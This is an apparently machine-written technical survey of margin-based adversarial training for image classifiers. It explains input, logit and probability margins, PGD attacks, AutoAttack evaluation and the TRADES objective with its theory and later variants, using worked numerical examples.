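# Calibrated distance-to-boundary regularisation in adversarial training and its relation to margin-based robustness objectives

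## Decision boundaries, margins and adversarial training

Calibrated distance-to-boundary regularisation is a loose name for a family of terms that researchers add to the training objective of a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The terms penalise examples that lie close to the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. They come from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, most often images, that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. Adversarial training, a leading defence, generates such inputs during training and teaches the classifier to answer them correctly.

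No standard algorithm is called "calibrated distance-to-boundary regularisation". *Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the closest wording, "calibrating distance regularization", for groups of classifiers that train together. Its regularisation term measures the distance between a model's outputs on a clean input and on its attacked version, not the distance from the input to the boundary. Methods that do measure the distance to the boundary mostly have other names. Any comparison therefore needs to define "distance", which researchers measure in several places, and "calibrated", which has four meanings in this literature.

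### Scores, probabilities and three margins

A neural-network classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and answers with the class whose logit is largest. The softmax function turns the logits z_1, …, z_K into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to every logit doesn't change these probabilities. Multiplying every logit by three changes them to about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002, but the predicted class stays the same because the classes keep their order. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class y. This loss approaches zero as p_y approaches 1.

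The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest-scoring classes tie. With more than two classes it consists of many pieces, one between each pair of neighbouring class regions, as *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) describes it. Three quantities express how far an example lies from the boundary:

- The input margin is the smallest change to the input, in a stated norm, that changes the classifier's answer. It is zero if the answer is already wrong.
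- The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit.
- The probability margin is the true class's predicted probability minus the largest other predicted probability.

Conventions differ slightly for misclassified examples. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) set the input margin of such an example to zero, since no change is needed to produce an error. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) measure the distance to any change in the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer is right, so a misclassified example can have a large margin. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) point out in *Does simple trump complex?* that some approximations return a negative number.

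A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The Euclidean norm is straight-line length. Most work on images uses the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single input value. The perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), is the largest change the attacker may make. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, it is usually 8/255 in the maximum norm, which means that each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8.

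The logit margin and the probability margin always have the same sign, and both are zero at a tie, but the same logit margin can correspond to different probability margins. Two classes with logits 1 and 0 give a logit margin of 1 and a probability margin of 0.46. Ten classes, one with logit 1 and nine with logit 0, give the same logit margin but a probability margin of only 0.15, because the nine other classes share most of the probability. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, prefer probabilities because they put all classes on one scale, whereas without normalisation, typical distances for one class may be ten times those for another.

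Both output margins can be computed in one pass through the network. Computing the input margin exactly is intractable for deep networks, so researchers run an attack that searches for the smallest change to the input that changes the network's answer. The size of the change it finds is an upper bound on the true distance. This bound can be fairly tight. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated input margins this way for a range of adversarially trained models and compared the share of correct examples with margins above 8/255 with the robust accuracy from a separate, standard set of attacks. The two figures differed on average by 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CIFAR-100.

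### Why a larger score need not mean a larger distance

For example, a classifier with two classes and two input numbers might multiply the inputs by the weights (3, 4), add the products and predict "positive" if the score is above zero. The input (1, 0.5), whose true class is positive, scores 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 5. This score serves as the logit margin. With two classes, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−score)), which gives the positive class a probability of 0.9933.

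An attacker has to lower the score by 5 to reach the boundary. Under the Euclidean norm, the shortest path runs directly opposite to the weight vector, whose length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Each unit of movement along this path lowers the score by 5, so the distance is 5/5 = 1, and the nearest boundary point is (0.4, −0.3). Under the maximum norm, the attacker can move both inputs by the same amount t at once, which lowers the score by 3t + 4t = 7t, so the distance is 5/7, or about 0.71.

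Now double the weights to (6, 8).

| | Weights (3, 4) | Weights (6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Score (logit margin) | 5 | 10 |
| Probability of the true class | 0.9933 | 0.99995 |
| Probability margin | 0.987 | 0.9999 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.0067 | 0.000045 |
| Euclidean distance to the boundary | 5/5 = 1 | 10/10 = 1 |
| Maximum-norm distance to the boundary | 5/7 = 0.71 | 10/14 = 0.71 |

Multiplying a deep network's last layer by a constant greater than one scales up all the logits. This can improve measures that depend on the size of the logits, but it changes no prediction and leaves the decision boundary where it was. Training can therefore satisfy a penalty on outputs by making the logits larger, without increasing any input's distance to the boundary.

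In the linear case, one simple remedy is to divide by the size of the weights. The distance to the boundary between any two classes is the gap between their logits divided by the dual norm of the difference between their weight vectors. The dual norm is the Euclidean length when the attacker's budget is Euclidean, and the sum of absolute values when the budget is in the maximum norm. These are the 5 and the 7 in the example. The other simple remedy is to fix the size of the weights in advance. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, restrict their analysis to linear classifiers whose weight vector has length 1. In the example, the weights become (0.6, 0.8) and the score becomes 1, which is the Euclidean distance to the boundary.

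In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) put a linear classifier on top of a frozen speech model. They observe that rescaling the classifier lowers the cross-entropy loss without moving a boundary, so they add a reward for the normalised distance to the boundary. Over twelve pairings of speech model and task, this step raised accuracy under attack by an average of 4.0 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clean speech by 1.1 points. However, they measure the distance in the space of the model's internal features, not in the space of sound waves. An answer is safe if the attack moves the features by less than the distance to the boundary, so a large feature margin helps only if something else limits that movement. Mousavi and colleagues train the speech model separately beforehand to limit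 it, and that training accounts for most of the gain, 46.4 points.

### The min-max objective and projected gradient descent

Adversarial training, in its standard form, does not compute any distance. It fixes a budget and asks for a low loss everywhere within it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the objective as

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

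where θ stands for the network's weights, x for an input, y for its true class, δ for the attacker's change and L for the loss. E is the average over examples. The inner maximisation is the attack: find the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training: adjust the weights so that even this worst loss is small.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training relies on projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting at the input or at a random point near it, the attack repeats the step

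x_(t+1) = Π [ x_t + α · sign(∇L) ]

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x_t, which points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The sign function keeps only whether each input value should go up or down, α is the step size, and Π moves any value that has left the budget back to its edge. The attack raises the loss, so it is really gradient ascent, but it is called descent because it descends the negative loss. *Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Huang, Menkovski and colleagues, 2021) follows a typical CIFAR-10 recipe of ten steps of 2/255 inside a budget of 8/255.

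On the linear example with weights (3, 4), a maximum-norm budget of 0.5 and steps of 0.2, PGD moves from (1, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.3) and then to (0.6, 0.1). The next step would reach (0.4, −0.1), which is outside the budget, so the projection returns it to (0.5, 0). The score there is 1.5, which is still positive, so the classification doesn't change. No perturbation within the budget could change it, because the maximum-norm distance to the boundary is 0.71. A budget of 0.8 would allow an attack to lower the score to 5 − 7 × 0.8 = −0.6 and change the classification.

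Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, call this lowest reachable logit margin the robust margin. Its sign shows whether an attack within the budget can succeed, but its size still depends on the scale of the weights. With the doubled weights, the loss at the attacked input falls from 0.20 to 0.05 under the budget of 0.5, but rises from 1.04 to 1.46 under the budget of 0.8. Adversarial training therefore discourages simply scaling up the weights on examples where the attack succeeds, but still rewards it on examples where the attack fails.

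To test how well PGD solves the inner problem, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found many separate local maxima with very similar loss values. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients would not do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate against the strongest attacks they tried. Training with ten attack steps requires ten extra gradient calculations before each update of the weights. Versions with one large step need less computation but can fail abruptly. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes how accuracy under PGD can drop to nearly zero within a few passes over the data while accuracy under the one-step attack climbs.

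### Measuring robustness with AutoAttack

Natural accuracy is the share of examples that a classifier gets right without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right under a stated attack and budget. If the attack were perfect, robust accuracy would equal the share of examples whose input margin exceeds the budget. Real attacks miss some changes that would succeed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on that share. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) pairs it with a lower bound, the share of examples for which a mathematical guarantee rules out any successful attack.

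A weak attack makes the upper bound too high to be useful, and the scale of the logits can cause this. When the probability of the true class is very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is so small that it is rounded to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Once they divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's predictions, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

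Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has since become the standard test. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically. One of these increases the cross-entropy loss, and the other increases a loss based on the ratio of two gaps between logits, which doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes without using gradients. An example counts as robust only if it withstands all four. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and lower by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models. They offer AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, and a defence that passes it may still fail against an attack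 designed specifically for it.

### Four meanings of "calibrated"

- Strength per example: the penalty or the loss counts for more on some examples than on others, as when Wang and colleagues give larger weights to examples with small or negative probability margins.
- Target distance per example: training pushes the boundary further from some examples than from others, because, as Huang and colleagues argue, a change within the budget can sometimes alter what an image really shows.
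- Confidence: predicted probabilities agree with the observed frequency of being right, so that nine in ten of the predictions made with probability 0.9 are correct.
- Surrogate loss: a differentiable loss that stands in for the count of errors is calibrated if driving it to its minimum at each input also drives the error there to its minimum.

These properties do not always occur together, and confidence calibration is the clearest example. Expected calibration error, the usual measure, groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by bin size. If a classifier is right on 80 of the 100 predictions it makes with probability 0.9, the gap for that bin is 0.1. The usual way to reduce this error is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number chosen on held-out data. Chiron and colleagues show that this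 does not change robustness. Their guaranteed radius is the logit margin divided by √2 times the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the logits can change as the input changes. Temperature scaling divides both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same number, so the radius stays the same.

Adversarial training can improve robustness without producing reliable confidence estimates. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) compares a wide range of adversarial training methods and finds that several raise robust accuracy but make the model's uncertainty a worse guide to which of its answers are wrong. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) instead trains the classifier to give low confidence to attacked inputs, whether or not its answer is correct, so that a user can reject them. The word "calibrated" in a paper's title therefore does not necessarily refer to distance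 to the boundary.

### Where the objectives measure closeness

MMA (Ding and colleagues) and DyART (*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, 2023) work directly in the input space. For each training example, they look for a nearby boundary point and push the boundary away from the example. Rescaling the logits does not increase the distance between the example and the boundary. Both methods have to search for the boundary during training, and the search locates it only approximately.

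Other objectives act on the logits. Chiron and colleagues, for instance, subtract a fixed offset from the true class's logit before computing the loss, so that the loss stays high until the logit margin is well above the offset. Larger weights alone would achieve this in an unconstrained network, so they also cap the Lipschitz constant, which means that a given logit margin guarantees a minimum distance to the decision boundary. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) reviews related methods under the heading of class-margin regularisation.

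Wang and colleagues use the probability margin to weight each example. Probability margins lie between −1 and 1, which makes examples easy to compare, but they saturate, so logit margins of 5 and 10 in the linear example both give a probability margin of about 1.

Another family of methods penalises the difference between the predictions on a clean input and on its attacked version. TRADES, the best known, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Li and colleagues use a squared difference, multiplied by a factor that grows when the other models in the group disagree about the example. TRADES does not locate the boundary, but its penalty tends to be large when the boundary lies within the budget, and Brooks and colleagues class it with the margin-maximising methods. The penalty also depends on the scale of the logits. In the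 linear example, doubling the weights leaves the distance to the boundary unchanged but alters how much the attack lowers the probability of the true class. Under a budget of 0.5, the drop shrinks from 0.18 to 0.05, and under a budget of 0.8, where the attack succeeds, it grows from 0.64 to 0.77.

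## How TRADES penalises closeness to the boundary

TRADES trains a classifier on both the ordinary loss on clean examples and a consistency penalty on the difference between clean and attacked predictions. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) derived these terms in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* by splitting the errors under attack into two kinds and bounding each. Their proof covers binary classification. The commonly used version handles many classes and has a different penalty, which weakens the link to distance from the boundary.

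### Natural error plus boundary error

Suppose there are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. The classifier computes a single score f(x) and predicts the class from its sign, so it is correct when f(x)·y is positive. Natural error is one minus natural accuracy, and robust error is one minus robust accuracy under a perfect attack. Boundary error is the share of examples that the classifier gets right but that lie within the budget ε of the decision boundary.

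The attacker may leave an input alone, so every example that is already wrong counts towards the robust error. The other contributions come from examples that the classifier gets right at x but wrong at some input x′ within the budget, and these are the examples in the boundary error. No example belongs to both groups, so

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error counts the examples whose input margin is zero, and boundary error counts those whose margin is positive but no larger than ε.

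Reducing one of these errors can increase the other. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already proved this for a simple artificial distribution, and Zhang and colleagues add a starker case. Their inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the interval is divided into stripes of width ε (ten stripes if ε = 0.1) whose true class alternates. The Bayes classifier, which always predicts the most likely class, follows the stripes exactly and makes no natural errors, but every input is within ε of a stripe's edge. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has no decision boundary, so it makes no boundary errors.

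| | Bayes classifier | Constant classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error | 0 | 1/2 |
| Boundary error | 1 | 0 |
| Robust error | 1 | 1/2 |

No classifier can get the robust error below 1/2 here. Each x in a negative stripe can be paired with x + ε in the positive stripe to its right. The attacker can move x + ε to x, where the classifier gives a single answer, which is wrong for one of the two points.

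The striped example proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but photographs may not resemble it. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), including Hongyang Zhang of the TRADES team, found gaps between the classes in real image datasets. They prove that, given such gaps, a function whose output changes slowly enough around each example can be both accurate and robust. In their view, accuracy drops in practice because current training methods either fail to produce such a function or generalise poorly to new images.

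Without a gap in the data, some boundary error is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues prove this for a family of smooth, single-peaked distributions that includes the Gaussian. If a classifier assigns each of two labels to half of such data, the share of data within ε of its boundary grows at least in proportion to ε when ε is small. For Gaussian data, a flat boundary makes this share as small as possible.

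### The upper bound, term by term

Both errors are counts, which do not change smoothly with the network's weights, so gradient methods cannot reduce them directly. Theorem 3.1 of the TRADES paper replaces them with differentiable quantities. For any λ > 0,

R_rob(f) − R\*_nat ≤ ψ⁻¹( R_φ(f) − R\*_φ ) + E [ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of φ( f(x) f(x′) / λ ) ]

The left side is the robust error minus R\*_nat, the lowest natural error any classifier could achieve on the data. φ is a surrogate loss, such as the hinge loss max(1 − a, 0), which is zero once a reaches 1. R_φ(f) is the average of φ(f(x)·y) over clean examples, and R\*_φ is the lowest value this average can take.

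The first term on the right bounds the excess natural error. This bound requires φ to be calibrated in the surrogate-loss sense, meaning that a small excess loss implies a small excess error, and ψ⁻¹ converts the excess loss into a bound on the excess error. For the hinge loss, the excess error is at most the excess loss. For the exponential loss exp(−a), ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²), so an excess loss of 0.02 allows an excess error of about 0.20. This guarantee applies to clean inputs and does not automatically extend to inputs under attack.

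The second term bounds the boundary error. The derivation first drops the condition that the model classifies the clean example correctly, and counts every example within ε of the boundary. For each of these, some allowed x′ has a score that is zero or opposite in sign to the score of x, so f(x)f(x′)/λ is zero or negative. All four losses that the paper lists are at least 1 when their argument is zero or negative, so φ is at least as large as the count it replaces. Since the penalty does not use the true class, it also applies to misclassified examples near the boundary, and developers can compute it on unlabelled images.

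In the linear example from the previous section, the clean score is 5, and the lowest attacked score is 1.5 under a budget of 0.5 and −0.6 under a budget of 0.8. The products of the clean and attacked scores are 7.5 and −3. With the hinge loss and λ = 1, the penalties are 0 and 4, while the correct counts are 0 and 1. Raising λ to 10 changes the penalties to 0.25 and 1.3, so the first is further from its correct count and the second is closer.

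Zhang and colleagues tested the bound on distinguishing handwritten 1s from 3s, with a perturbation budget of 0.1 on pixel values between 0 and 1. The two sides of the bound differed by only 0.006 to 0.007, which they take as evidence that it is tight. However, the robust error was itself only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it bounds.

### What the lower bound establishes

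Theorem 3.2 gives a matching lower bound. For any calibrated loss φ that falls to zero as its argument grows, and any θ between 0 and 1, there is a distribution, a classifier and a λ for which the excess robust error is exactly θ and the upper bound holds with almost no slack. Improving the bound for all distributions and classifiers at once therefore requires further assumptions.

The theorem's proof uses an unusual case in which all the data sit at two points, where the positive class is at least as likely as the negative one, and the classifier's score is negative everywhere. This classifier has no decision boundary, so its boundary error is zero and all its errors are natural errors. Because f(x)f(x′) is always positive, a small enough λ makes the penalty negligible. The construction tests only the first term of the bound. It does not show how tight the penalty is for a classifier whose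 boundary passes near the data, which is the situation the penalty is meant to prevent.

### From the bound to the training algorithm

For two classes, the theory suggests minimising the average of φ(f(x)·y) + max φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ). Zhang and colleagues leave out ψ⁻¹ for simplicity and rely on λ to make up for it. To handle more classes, they replace φ with a loss that compares two vectors of outputs, an extension they call a heuristic. The theorems do not cover this step. The paper writes the comparison as a cross-entropy, while the usual form of TRADES has the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

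loss = −log p_y(x) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

Here p(x) is the vector of predicted probabilities, and KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p_i log(p_i/q_i) over the classes. The weight β equals 1/λ and multiplies the penalty, whereas λ previously appeared inside the loss.

The theory's penalty discourages uncertain clean predictions even if no attack can change them, because the product f(x)f(x′) is large only when both scores have the same sign and are well away from zero. The KL penalty is zero whenever the two predictions agree, even if both are uncertain. For example, if a classifier gives both classes a probability of 0.5 at every input, then every input lies on the boundary. The theory's penalty is φ(0), which is at least 1, but the KL penalty is zero.

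Cross-entropy keeps part of the original effect because it equals KL plus the entropy of the clean prediction, which measures how uncertain that prediction is. For the 50:50 classifier, cross-entropy is log 2, or about 0.69. The entropy doesn't depend on x′, so the attack is the same with either penalty, but the weight updates differ.

Training repeats three steps for each batch of images:

1. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each image. At the clean image itself the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and the attack would have no direction to follow.
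2. Run PGD to raise the divergence. For CIFAR-10 the paper takes ten steps of 0.007 within a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.
3. Update the weights to lower the clean cross-entropy plus β times the divergence at the attacked image.

The attack in step 2 maximises the same divergence that step 3 penalises, without using the true class. If the network misclassifies an image, the largest change in its output may be towards the correct class, and the penalty discourages that change too. MART, a later variant, gives misclassified examples more weight in the penalty.

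The attack is essential to TRADES. Stability training, an earlier approach, also compares predictions on clean and altered images, but it alters the images with random noise. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, stability training reached 94.64% natural accuracy and 0.15% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. TRADES with β = 6 reached 84.92% natural and 56.61% robust accuracy.

They also trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, with values of β from 0.1 to 5. Subtracting robust accuracy from natural accuracy gives the boundary error:

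| β | Natural error (%) | Boundary error (%) | Robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.69 | 64.78 | 73.47 |
| 1 | 12.99 | 42.33 | 55.32 |
| 3 | 16.18 | 34.15 | 50.33 |
| 5 | 18.28 | 31.08 | 49.36 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 cuts the boundary error by 22 points and adds 4 points of natural error. Raising it from 3 to 5 cuts the boundary error by 3 points and adds 2 points of natural error. PGD misses some successful attacks, so the true boundary errors are higher than measured. Zhang and colleagues set β to 1 or 6 in their main experiments, and 6 has become the usual choice.

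The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge measured distance directly, scoring each model by the smallest change to an image that made it fail under the five best attacks submitted. An entry based on TRADES came first among about 2,000 submissions, with a mean Euclidean distance 11.41% above that of the runner-up. The attacks had access only to the models' predictions, so stronger attacks might have found shorter distances. The loss was also only one of the choices behind the entry.

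### When the penalty and the flip disagree

Two two-class examples show how much the KL penalty differs from a measure of distance. Each pair of probabilities lists the true class first. In example A, an attack moves the prediction from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), and it stays correct. In example B, an attack moves the prediction from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.45, 0.55), and it becomes wrong.

| | Example A | Example B |
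|---|---|---|
| Does the answer flip? | No | Yes |
| KL divergence | 0.226 | 0.020 |
| Squared distance | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Theory's penalty (hinge loss, λ = 1) | 0.11 | 1.04 |
| Clean cross-entropy | 0.105 | 0.598 |
| TRADES loss (β = 6) | 1.46 | 0.72 |
| Cross-entropy at the attacked input | 0.51 | 0.80 |

KL is eleven times as large for the harmless change as for the successful attack. Squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between the probabilities, is also larger for the harmless change. Adding the clean loss does not reverse this order at β = 6. The theory's penalty, with the difference between the two logits as the score f, is correctly larger for the successful attack. So is the cross-entropy at the attacked input, which standard adversarial training minimises.

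The KL penalty measures how much the prediction changes, but whether the answer flips also depends on the clean prediction. With two classes, an attack must move the prediction from (p, 1 − p) to at least (0.5, 0.5) to flip the answer. The KL divergence between these two predictions sets a threshold equal to log 2 minus the entropy of the clean prediction, which is 0.368 for p = 0.9 and only 0.005 for p = 0.55. If no perturbation within the budget ε reaches this threshold, the answer cannot flip and the input margin exceeds ε. The clean loss raises the threshold by making the network more confident in the true class, and the penalty lowers the divergence an attack can reach, so TRADES controls distance to the boundary only through the two terms together.

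### Other ways to measure the difference

Adversarial logit pairing, which predates TRADES, penalises the Euclidean distance between the clean and attacked logits. If the second logit stays at zero in both examples, this distance is 1.79 for example A and 0.40 for example B, so the penalty is larger for example A, as it is with KL. The method's attack raises the classification loss, and its objective can also include that loss at the attacked input, where the loss is higher for example B. Zhang and colleagues object that the logit distance has no theoretical guarantee, but their own guarantee does not cover the multi-class KL penalty either.

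#### Squared distance

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, criticise the demand that predictions stay the same throughout the budget. The true class probabilities can vary between nearby inputs, for instance where an image is ambiguous. Adversarial training fits the prediction at every x′ to the true probabilities at x, so even a model that had learned the true probabilities everywhere would not minimise its objective. They argue that this makes the model too smooth. Their proposed objective, SCORE, matches the prediction at x′ to the true probabilities at x′ instead.

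Nobody knows the true probabilities at x′, so training cannot minimise SCORE directly. Pang and colleagues get around this with the triangle inequality, which says that the direct distance between two points is never longer than a route through a third. If the loss is a true distance, the SCORE objective differs from the adversarial-training objective by at most a constant, the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Minimising the adversarial-training objective therefore also lowers SCORE until that objective falls below the constant. SCORE can then start to rise again, which they offer as an explanation for overfitting late in adversarial training.

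The triangle inequality also relates TRADES to standard adversarial training. For any true distance and β ≥ 1, the TRADES objective is at least as large as the adversarial-training objective and at most 1 + 2β times as large. At β = 6 the factor is 13, so the upper bound is loose. KL is not a true distance, because it is asymmetric and violates the triangle inequality.

Pang and colleagues use the squared distance between the probability vectors because training with true distances worked poorly in their experiments. The squared distance also violates the triangle inequality, but a version of their bound still applies. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, replacing KL with squared distance in TRADES raised natural accuracy from 81.47% to 83.50%. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack went from 49.14% to 49.44%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. The boundary error, which is natural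 accuracy minus robust accuracy, rose from 32.3% to 34.1%. The squared penalty therefore made the network more accurate on natural examples but did not keep the boundary away from more of the examples it classified correctly.

The squared distance between two probability vectors is at most 2, while KL has no upper limit, so using squared distance limits how much a few extreme changes can dominate training. For example, when a prediction moves from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.01, 0.99), KL is 4.50 and the squared distance is 1.92. Pang and colleagues also found that, in larger networks trained with a million generated images, β = 3 or 4 gave higher natural accuracy than 6 at nearly the same robust accuracy.

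#### Splitting KL into two losses

Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, keep KL but take it apart. They prove that it has the same gradients as the sum of two simpler losses:

¼ Σ_j Σ_k p_j p_k (Δ_jk − Δ′_jk)² − Σ_j p_j log p′_j

Here p and p′ are the clean and attacked probabilities, Δ_jk is the gap between the clean logits of classes j and k, and Δ′_jk is the same gap under attack. The first part is a weighted squared error that acts only on the clean logits, through Δ_jk, and treats everything else as constant. The second part is a cross-entropy that acts only on the attacked logits and uses the clean prediction as its target.

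In example A with β = 6, the cross-entropy part of the penalty raises the attacked logit of the true class with a gradient of 6 × 0.3 = 1.8. The squared part lowers the clean logit of that class with a gradient of 6 × 0.16 ≈ 0.97, while the ordinary clean loss raises it with a gradient of only 0.10. In example B, the penalty lowers the clean logit with a gradient of 0.60 and the clean loss raises it with a gradient of 0.45. Real updates mix these effects because the clean and attacked logits come from the same network, but the penalty still pulls clean and attacked predictions towards each other. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by making the network less confident on clean images.

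In *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025) change the squared part in two ways. They let it act on the attacked logits too, and they replace the weights p_j p_k with weights computed from the average prediction for the true class, because the original weights emphasise the wrong class when an individual prediction is wrong.

A test on CIFAR-100 measures the effects of the two changes separately. The baseline, a strengthened version of TRADES, had 62.87% natural accuracy and 30.29% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Rewriting KL in its split form gave nearly the same figures, as the proof predicts. Letting the squared part act on both sets of logits gave 62.69% and 30.42%. Then adding the class-average weights gave 65.76% and 31.91%, so the weights account for most of the gain. The boundary error rose from 32.6% to 33.9%, so the improvement again came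 from fewer natural errors. On CIFAR-10 with generated training data, the new loss reached 67.75% robust accuracy, compared with 67.31% for the same recipe with KL, and the boundary error fell from 25.1% to 24.4%.

Cui, Zhu and colleagues also report larger "decision boundary margins" than TRADES for almost all CIFAR-100 classes. For each class, they average the predicted probabilities over its images, then subtract the highest average for any other class from the average for the true class. This is a probability margin for a whole class and can grow without any change in the distance from an image to the boundary.

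#### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Other recent work combines the existing measures. *RegMix* (2025) adds KL terms in both directions, because the value of KL depends on which prediction comes first. *D2R* (2025) combines KL, which is sensitive to small changes in probability, with squared error, which measures the overall deviation. Neither combination would change which of the two examples above receives the larger penalty. The sum of KL in both directions is 0.54 for example A and 0.04 for example B, a larger ratio than with KL in one direction.

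Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, treat TRADES as a standard benchmark but question its aim of keeping predictions constant. They argue that a network's internal response should change with the input as long as the final answer stays the same. Part of their evidence comes from standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where they weakened or removed the training attacks only on correctly classified images that an attack could flip with a tenth of the usual budget. Robust accuracy hardly changed, but it fell markedly when they weakened the attacks on the other images. Attack strength may have mattered so little for the images near the boundary because they would need about ten times their current margin to withstand the full budget.

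Their own penalty attacks each of two altered copies of an image, such as two crops, and blends the results. It then measures the difference between the prediction on the blend and the two clean predictions blended in the same proportions. The target therefore depends on the blend's proportions, whereas TRADES compares the prediction on every attacked version of an image with a single clean prediction.

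## Whether minimising the surrogate loss minimises robust error

On clean inputs, minimising a calibrated surrogate loss also minimises the error. Under attack, no convex loss, including two-class cross-entropy, guarantees that minimising it minimises the robust error for every data distribution. Some convex losses guarantee this for particular kinds of data, and some non-convex losses guarantee it for every distribution.

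### Calibration without an attacker

As in the TRADES theory, suppose there are two classes, a score f(x) whose sign gives the answer, and a loss φ(f(x)·y). Let η be the probability that an example found at input x is positive. For an ambiguous image, η may be well below 1. A classifier that gives x the score a has an average loss there, called the conditional risk, of

C(η, a) = η φ(a) + (1 − η) φ(−a).

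The lowest possible error at x is the smaller of η and 1 − η, which a classifier achieves by choosing the likelier class. Calibration requires that whenever the conditional surrogate risk of a sequence of scores approaches its minimum, their classification error also approaches its minimum.

When η = 0.7, the conditional risk of the hinge loss is lowest at a score of 1, where it is 0.6, and is at least 1 for every zero or negative score. For the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−a)), which is the two-class cross-entropy, the lowest conditional risk is 0.611, at a score of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and negative scores have a risk above log 2, or 0.693. With either loss, a score whose conditional risk is close enough to the minimum must have the right sign. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) restates the general rule from earlier work that a convex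 loss that is differentiable at zero is calibrated exactly when its slope there is negative.

When η = 0.5 and the loss φ is convex, a score of zero minimises the conditional risk, because the average of φ(a) and φ(−a) is never below φ(0). Without an attacker this does no harm, because predicting either class gives an error of 1/2.

Calibration concerns one input at a time, and consistency is the corresponding property for a whole data distribution. A loss is consistent if, for any sequence of classifiers whose average loss approaches the lowest possible value, the error also approaches its lowest possible value. The two properties are equivalent when there is no attacker and no restriction on the classifier, because its scores at different inputs can then vary independently. Minimising the average loss therefore amounts to minimising the conditional risk at each input.

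### What an attacker changes

Under attack, the loss at x is the largest value of φ within the budget. For a positive example this comes from the lowest score nearby, and for a negative example from the highest. The conditional risk becomes

η φ(lowest score within ε of x) + (1 − η) φ(−highest score within ε of x).

Changing the score at one input now changes the loss of every example within ε of it, so the loss can no longer be minimised separately at each input. Meunier and colleagues show that the minimum conditional risk stays the same, because a classifier with a constant score around x can still reach it. However, a classifier can now also come close to this minimum with scores of both signs around x, and then an attack succeeds whichever class is correct.

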